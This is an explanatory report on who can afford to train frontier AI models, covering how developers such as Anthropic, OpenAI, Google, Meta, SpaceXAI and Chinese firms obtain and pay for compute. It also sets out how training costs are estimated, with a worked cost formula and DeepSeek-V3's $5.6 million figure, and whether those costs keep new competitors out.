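# Who can afford to train frontier AI: training costs, compute deals between competitors, model prices and reliance on one developer's commercial incentives

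## How AI developers obtain computing power and pay for it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Their largest expense is compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models. People measure it in chips, operations, electrical power or money. Few developers own all the compute they need. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also compete with it.

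How an AI developer funds its work matters to people outside the company because many of them come to depend on what it does. They are relying on one developer's commercial incentives when something they depend on, such as access to a model, a price or a piece of safety work, lasts only while that company finds it profitable. Working out when this happens and whether it matters requires some basic facts about where computing power comes from and who pays for it.

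### Chips, data centres and cloud providers

An AI chip is a processor designed to do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which make up most of the work of training and running a model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016, and its 2022 flagship, the H100, cost $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. But the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the 2016 chip, so the price of a chip is a poor guide to the price of computing. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert their computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

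A developer with billions in the bank may still have to wait for AI chips, or pay extra to avoid waiting, because the supply depends on a few companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, and does so mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex of the machines that TSMC needs. Chip output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers allows. Epoch AI notes that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get.

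A data centre houses thousands of these chips working together, along with networking, storage, cooling and power delivery, and it also requires a building and land. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost. A single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and runs day and night, so developers often state their compute in gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

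Cloud providers own data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and Oracle and CoreWeave also rent to AI developers. Usually the provider buys and installs the chips, and the developer pays for computing time. A young company can therefore train a very large model without first raising the money to build a data centre, but the provider decides how much capacity it gets and when.

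### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds a very large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing those numbers step by step to improve the network's output. Later stages shape how the model behaves towards users. The final training run is the whole computation that produces a released model, including these later stages.

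The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers also run experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models that the company never releases. All of this, including the final runs, is called R&D compute. A quoted price for "training a model" may cover only the final run, which can be the smaller part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and other developers show a similar pattern.

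A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers, and that cost is the same however many people later use it. The cost of inference, which means running the trained model to answer users, rises with every request. Developers usually measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and many charge business customers by the token.

Much of the same hardware can both train models and serve customers, so developers must continually decide how to divide it. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while training the next model brings in none until that model is on sale, and perhaps not then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

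### The path of a dollar

AI developers get their money from investors or customers, and the balance between the two can change very fast. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it had to publish its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $1.163 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for each dollar from customers, and investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion and took in $16.286 billion, or 55 cents of spending for each dollar of revenue.

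Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses paying by usage brought in about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue for the 2026 half-year. For each dollar of revenue, compute cost 55 cents and all other operating expenses, including staff and their share-based pay, came to about 49 cents. Expenses therefore exceeded revenue by about four cents per dollar, resulting in an operating loss of $693 million for the period.

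Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the half-year, Kahn writes, or about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Some of that may have gone on things other than compute, so serving customers accounts for at most about 15 of the 55 cents spent on compute. The rest probably went on developing new models. If those models are good enough, customers pay to use them, and that revenue pays for more compute.

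Anthropic has to secure computing power before it can earn revenue from it. It commits to capacity years ahead, while many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Investors provide money in the meantime. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in late May 2026, according to Tully. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested significant sums in Anthropic, while also renting compute to it, selling competing AI products and paying to use its models. Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can therefore return to Amazon as payment for computing time.

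Fast revenue growth doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Because those charges exceed the entire loss, the loss alone is weak evidence about compute. Better evidence is the profit margin that Anthropic calculates without such charges or pay in shares, which fell from 19% to 15%. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that the company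 spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI pays for computing power in the same way, but seems to rely more on investors. Its annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A year of revenue at the August rate would not have covered that spending, let alone staff pay.

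It is unclear how long investors will keep paying for computing power, but there is currently no sign that a lack of funding is the bottleneck. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's build-out that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Rental prices fit that view. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that developers could pay for more chips than providers had to rent.

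### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. Their frontier AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, each use only part of their parent company's chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as firms that pay to use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with the rest of Google. At Meta, many of the chips run the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips roughly evenly between that work and frontier AI.

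Google and Meta can pay for chips with profits from advertising and other established businesses, so no AI model has to earn the money back soon. DeepMind is limited by how Google divides its chips, because the cloud business can't rent out a chip that is being used to train Gemini. Google's funds are also limited. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the build-out. Meta has needed more computing power than it owns, and since late 2025 it has signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

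OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their computing power. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings, equipment and other capital goods in the first half of 2026, about a nineteenth of its compute bill. OpenAI has kept adding suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

Anthropic has started to change how it obtains computing power. Under a programme named Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic pays to equip the data centres for its own use, in some cases by buying the chips. According to Forlini, the company expects this to provide a growing share of its compute and make it less dependent on its competitors. It will still depend on other firms for the sites and chips.

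SpaceXAI builds frontier models, owns the data centres to train them in, and rents a large part of that capacity to a direct rival. None of the other developers does this on the same scale. Formerly a separate firm named xAI, it is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and its models are called Grok. Its two main sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, together provide about 1 gigawatt. The company brought the first cluster of chips online there in 122 days by converting an existing factory (Fortune, 2026). In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and it also has a deal with Google. Musk wrote on social media that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog).

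Developers thus own and rent computing power to varying degrees. Google, for example, owns chips, trains models on them, rents out chips to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and rents more from SpaceX.

### Where Chinese developers fit

Six of the most notable Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google and Meta, are large companies with other businesses to draw on. Z.ai and MiniMax depend on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

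Chinese developers differ from American ones mainly in their supply of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Huawei's Ascend series, a Chinese alternative, accounted for only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia while they try out domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), perhaps a third of the country's total.

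Chinese developers also have much less revenue to put back into compute. The six leading firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and some of that revenue comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Z.ai and MiniMax were each losing more than $10 for every dollar they earned when they went public, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Yet compute made up a similar share of spending at Z.ai, MiniMax and Anthropic, between 54% and 62%, according to an Epoch AI breakdown based mostly on 2025 figures.

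## What it costs to train a frontier model, and how developers compare

Published figures for the cost of training an AI model range from a few million dollars to several billion. Some developers use far more compute than others, but much of the spread comes from people using "training cost" to mean four different things: the final training run at rental prices, the same run on hardware the developer bought, a company's R&D compute for a year, and the whole cost of developing a model, including staff.

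### Four meanings of training cost

The rental cost of a final run is the number of chips used, multiplied by the hours they ran and the hourly price of renting one from a cloud provider. Outsiders can look up rental prices, so this is the easiest cost to estimate. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) write in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that this method tends to overestimate what frontier developers spend, because they usually own their chips or negotiate private prices. In their comparison, estimates from rental prices averaged about twice the developer's own spending on hardware and electricity.

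Amortised cost is a suitable measure of a final training run for a developer that buys its hardware. It spreads the purchase price over the hardware's useful life and counts only the part used up in the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, and estimated that the final run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million including electricity. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, so a company with only $40 million could not have trained GPT-4 on its own chips.

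Amortising has a similar effect on a company's yearly accounts. SpaceXAI spent about $6 billion on its Colossus site in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that only about $300 million of that may have appeared as an R&D expense that year, because the site opened in September and the company would spread the cost over about six years.

Yearly R&D compute is a total for a company rather than for a single model, so it includes training runs that never lead to a product. For example, Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, but it never released the model. That run counts towards Meta's R&D compute but not towards the cost of any model that people can use.

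A model's total development cost covers staff and all the compute used from the first experiments to publication. Cottier and colleagues estimated this cost for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff costs, including pay in shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 65%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures involve a good deal of guesswork, because the researchers had to assume how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share and 941 listed contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

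The study estimates that hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million over the whole of development. If hardware was 47% to 65% of the total, developing the model cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. The study also gives figures of $40 million and $800 million for GPT-4, so people can quote it to make the model look cheap or expensive.

### Calculating the cost of a final run

Most outside estimates start from the number of arithmetic operations in a run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars with this formula:

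cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak operations per second is the manufacturer's stated speed for the chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the first part of the formula gives the number of chip-hours.

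An illustrative training run of 5×10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $0.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would need about 400 million chip-hours, or about five and a half months on 100,000 chips.

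Outsiders rarely know the utilisation or the price. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% plausible for most of training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Within those ranges, the cost of the illustrative run changes as follows:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
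| 25% | 562 million | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |

Two analysts who agree exactly on how much computation a model took can thus differ almost fivefold on what it cost.

The cost also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Much of this work is inference, which uses the chips less fully. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, so even specialists have little evidence for an estimate. If a fifth of the operations in the example ran at 10% utilisation and the rest at 35%, the cost at $2 an hour would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion.

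A developer can also save money by training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu give the H800's speed as 1.513×10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. At that speed, the example training run would cost about $0.5 billion if utilisation stayed at 35%.

### How much of R&D compute goes on final runs

Denain and Wu used the same formula to calculate how much of MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute spending went into final runs, the ones that produced released models. Both companies had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, where final runs took about 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024, or roughly $480 million. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in the twelve months ending in September 2025, or roughly $32 million, and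 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in the twelve months ending in June 2025, or roughly $27 million.

Developers pay for the compute behind a model some months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore matched each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting one quarter later. They took the number of operations in each training run from Epoch AI's database, and estimated a range when the developer had published too little. They then ran the formula 50,000 times, drawing different values for utilisation, price and any uncertain operation counts. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period.

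The error ranges are wide. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million to train (90% interval). Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%). The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the researchers could exclude Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Still, MiniMax may differ from the other two companies mainly because it makes video models.

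The totals also have problems. Z.ai's $216 million covers only compute bought from outside providers, and the company also owns some hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million of R&D compute for just the first nine months of 2025. That figure and the MiniMax total can both be right only if the company spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024, or if the two figures count different things.

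None of this changes the main finding that most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. The gap between final runs and other work is somewhat smaller when measured in operations rather than dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Firms behind the frontier may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, which would raise the share of compute used for final runs, but three companies are too few to test this.

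In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. The later shares imply about ten times for OpenAI, eight for Z.ai and four for MiniMax. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because a company's R&D compute for a year includes research for models released much later. Even so, estimating a company's R&D compute from its final runs now requires a multiplier much larger than 1.2.

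### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million. The model performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests, so the figure drew a lot of attention, often alongside American figures that measured something else.

DeepSeek's figure is the rental cost of the final run. According to the company's technical report, the run took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the main training on text and the later stages that let the model handle longer passages and shaped its behaviour. The company acknowledged that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's price of $34,000 each, before servers and networking.

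The number is believable for what it measures, and a different hourly price wouldn't change it much. At hourly prices of $1.50 to $3.00, the run would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Other developers have also trained large models quite cheaply. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a survey of training costs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the American start-up Arcee spent less than $20 million on its model Trinity-Large, including staff and data. It also estimates about $12 million for the later DeepSeek V3.2 and up to $35 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Those two estimates are weaker evidence because both extrapolate from what DeepSeek disclosed about V3.

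The American models with published estimates cost much more than DeepSeek-V3. *AI's Never Just One Thing* quotes Epoch AI's estimates of $334 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about sixty times DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million, and $218 million for Grok 3. The $5.6 million covers a single training run, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute for a whole year, which is about nine hundred times as much.

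DeepSeek's R&D compute must have cost well over $5.6 million. If its final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, a $5.6 million run would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough, and probably low for the company as a whole, because DeepSeek also trained other models around that time.

### What the largest developers spend on R&D

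No two of the largest developers publish the same measure of R&D spending. The newest figures that allow any comparison are these:

| Developer | Period | Amount | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | R&D compute | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $19 billion | all R&D expenses | reported |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | R&D compute | reported, from company projections |
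| Google | 2025 | $16.76 billion | mostly shared AI R&D, including staff | Alphabet's annual accounts |
| Meta | 2025 | no figure | | |
| SpaceXAI | 2024 | less than $1.176 billion | all R&D compute; the limit includes other R&D | SpaceX's share-sale filing |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | R&D compute from outside providers | listing documents |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | R&D compute | listing documents |

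OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 were $34 billion. The company didn't publish the accounts, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that the writer Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. The estimate of $8 billion for R&D compute is less certain than the total, because it relies on reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. The other $11 billion of R&D expenses presumably went mainly to staff and data.

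The figure for Anthropic comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported the company's projections for 2025 in December of that year. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic expected to spend on training as R&D compute. It then uses a reported profit margin to calculate a further $2.7 billion for serving customers, which brings the total to $6.8 billion.

Anthropic's later filing offers a way to check the $6.8 billion total for 2025. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of that year at $4.381 billion. Anthropic spent $2.334 billion of that in the first half, according to EconoTimes, which leaves about $2 billion for the third quarter. It would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the total, which is quite plausible given how fast it was growing. These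 figures don't confirm how the money was divided between R&D and serving customers. However, R&D remained the larger part in the first half of 2026, when *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that it took most of the $8.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic therefore probably spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

Google's figure comes from a line in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, called "Alphabet-level activities". The line is mostly shared AI research, but also includes some philanthropy and central legal and personnel costs. Epoch AI estimates that the AI part was running at $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Since this covers staff as well as compute, it should be compared with OpenAI's $19 billion rather than its $8 billion.

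Google also gets more compute per dollar because it mostly uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests that an hour of compute equivalent to one H100 may cost Google less than a dollar, under half the price of renting Nvidia chips. Google could therefore have spent less than OpenAI on R&D compute and still had more of it.

Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between frontier AI and its other businesses. It said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core social media business, so its total capital spending is a poor guide to what it spends on frontier models.

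SpaceX has published more, but its figures cover an AI business that includes the social network X. That business had R&D expenses of $1.176 billion in 2024, which is an upper limit on the cost of the lab's R&D compute that year. In 2025, its R&D expense for infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion, and depreciation on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion. The company didn't give the starting levels, so outsiders can't calculate a total for the year.

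### How much compute each developer uses

Because prices differ so much, a count of chips is often a better comparison than dollars. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers had available for R&D and inference together. The table gives its central estimates in H100-equivalents, with the range that it considers 90% likely for December 2025:

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% range for December 2025 |
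|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 |

All five had at least three times as much compute as a year earlier. OpenAI had the highest central estimate, but its range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either could have been ahead.

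The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million, very close to the first.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Spending suggests a bigger gap, since Anthropic reportedly paid only 42% as much as OpenAI for compute in 2025. But spending may understate Anthropic's capacity, because Anthropic uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, and much of its capacity may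 have arrived late in the year. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is some evidence that Anthropic's total is large.

The number of chips that Google and Meta own is fairly well known, but the share that goes to frontier AI is less certain. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 32% to 67%, and the share for Meta's lab at 33% to 81%. It calls its reasoning about Meta "pretty rough". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed. The main uncertainty is whether part of an expansion opened before the end of the year. Epoch AI's figure for SpaceXAI when it launched the estimates was 615,000, slightly below the figure in its documentation.

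Leaving out the chips that serve customers makes it easier to compare what developers can train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind was using roughly a million. If Anthropic split its chips the same way as its reported spending, about 60% of them, or 700,000, went to R&D. Anthropic would then have been closer to OpenAI in R&D compute than its budget suggests.

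The December 2025 figures are well out of date for some developers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1 and about 200,000 more as the Indiana campus grew. These additions would bring Anthropic's total to nearly 1.7 million, not counting any other new capacity. SpaceX had about 1.4 million at its two Colossus sites by the middle of the year, and Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of those remained for SpaceXAI's own use. Another 280,000 or so were due to go to Google from October. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 suggests that its compute will more than triple over the year, to more than 5 million. Epoch AI has published no comparable update for DeepMind or Meta.

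### How the cost of a final run has grown

Cottier and colleagues tracked the cost of the final training runs of 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten models with the most training compute when it was released. The amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine months. At rental prices, the cost grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. The most expensive run of 2017, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000, and GPT-4's cost more than sixty times as much.

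The growth rate in training costs is more reliable than the estimates for individual models, because errors in those estimates matter less over eight years. According to the study, the individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs. Gemini Ultra was estimated to cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although it took more computation to train. Google has its own chips, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, and the method assumed those chips had lost more than half their value before training began.

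From this trend, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth since then seems to have been somewhat slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the inflation-adjusted cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is about 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the range in the 2024 study. It would put the record at about $400 million in amortised cost, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced more than $700 million.

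The most expensive training run may have cost more than the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, which covers the costs of only some models. The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their models or how much data they used. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. He may have been using a broader measure of cost or have known of undisclosed runs.

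Developers have enough chips for a run above $1 billion. The illustrative run of 5×10²⁶ operations, which would cost $0.8 billion at rental prices, would have taken OpenAI less than three weeks using all the R&D compute it had at the end of 2025. A run three times as large would have cost about $2.4 billion and taken eight weeks, though OpenAI would have had to stop its other research during that time.

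## Whether the cost keeps other firms out

Only a handful of companies spend billions of dollars a year on R&D compute. The cost may keep other firms out, or they may be able to enter the business if it looks profitable enough. Whether they can enter matters to people who rely on one developer, because a new competitor would give them an alternative if that developer raised its prices or withdrew a model.

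### What counts as a barrier to entry

A barrier to entry lets established firms earn high profits without attracting new competitors, but economists disagree about what counts as one. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers bear and established firms don't. By his definition, a $5 billion R&D bill is not a barrier, because OpenAI had to pay it too. Joe Bain also counted economies of scale, since a newcomer may have to be so large that its own entry pushes prices below its costs. Bain's definition is more useful here because customers care whether a rival enters the market, whatever the reason.

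A high cost doesn't keep out a well-funded firm that expects to earn the money back. But much of the cost of developing AI is sunk. A developer that gives up can sell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on failed experiments. Established developers have already spent this money, so they can respond to a newcomer by cutting prices close to the cost of running their models.

A chip shortage isn't a barrier either if it is temporary and affects everyone. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. A shortage can last longer when a government causes it. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, reduced its capital spending in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. American export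 rules were partly responsible. Supply to Chinese firms improved in 2026, but Rhodium thinks tensions between China and the United States could reduce it again.

### Why high fixed costs favour a few large firms

The cost of developing a model is a fixed cost, because it doesn't depend on the number of customers. Copying the finished model onto more chips costs almost nothing, and a successful developer charges customers much more than it costs to serve them. The developer with the most customers can therefore recover a given development cost with the least revenue from each.

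Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on AI models, and developers keep 70 cents of each dollar after paying for inference. That leaves developers $42 billion in total to spend on development. If staying at the frontier costs $6 billion a year, seven developers of equal size can break even, but a firm with only a tenth of the market can't. If the cost rises to $20 billion, only two can break even. Growth in the market doesn't necessarily help newcomers, because when customers want the best model, the leaders have good reason to spend their extra revenue on building a better one.

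The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek similarly argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leading developers too, but thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

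### The argument that cost is a barrier

For the cost of training to keep other firms out, four things have to be true:

1. A frontier model requires billions of dollars of R&D compute a year.
2. Few firms can raise that much money or find that much capacity.
3. Followers can't get close for much less.
4. Being close is not good enough commercially.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. If a follower can cheaply build a slightly less advanced model that customers are happy with, the leaders' spending won't protect them from competition.

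In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute and Anthropic about $4.1 billion. The leaders chose to spend that much, and a more frugal company might have managed with less. But SpaceXAI, a more recent entrant, also needed billions, including about $6 billion for its Colossus site in 2024.

### Whether newcomers can find the money and the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% between them. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, image and video models, and smaller developers of language models.

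Whether the five developers' share is less than half depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in use if each took three months to start working, or about 12 million if each took six. Epoch AI's later central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller.

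Other firms are already using the remaining compute, so a newcomer would have to outbid them. This makes entry expensive but not impossible, though it could become much harder if the leaders keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two leaders that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow by a third more than the world total each year. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but in that case even a rich newcomer might not find enough chips.

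Hutcheson's case study of Anthropic is the best evidence that a developer can borrow on this scale. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the programme, of which about $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

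A newcomer might struggle to borrow on the same terms as Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders provided $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's support, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part, partly because they are also repaid last. Even these lenders were lending to a company with billions in revenue, so their terms are weak evidence of what a firm with no customers would be offered.

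Chinese start-ups offer better evidence about firms outside the leading group. According to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on Rhodium's research, leading start-ups including Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is roughly four times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. But the money came from selling shares, and Rhodium thinks further expansion depends on the stock market staying strong. Rhodium considers both finance and chips limits on new AI infrastructure in China.

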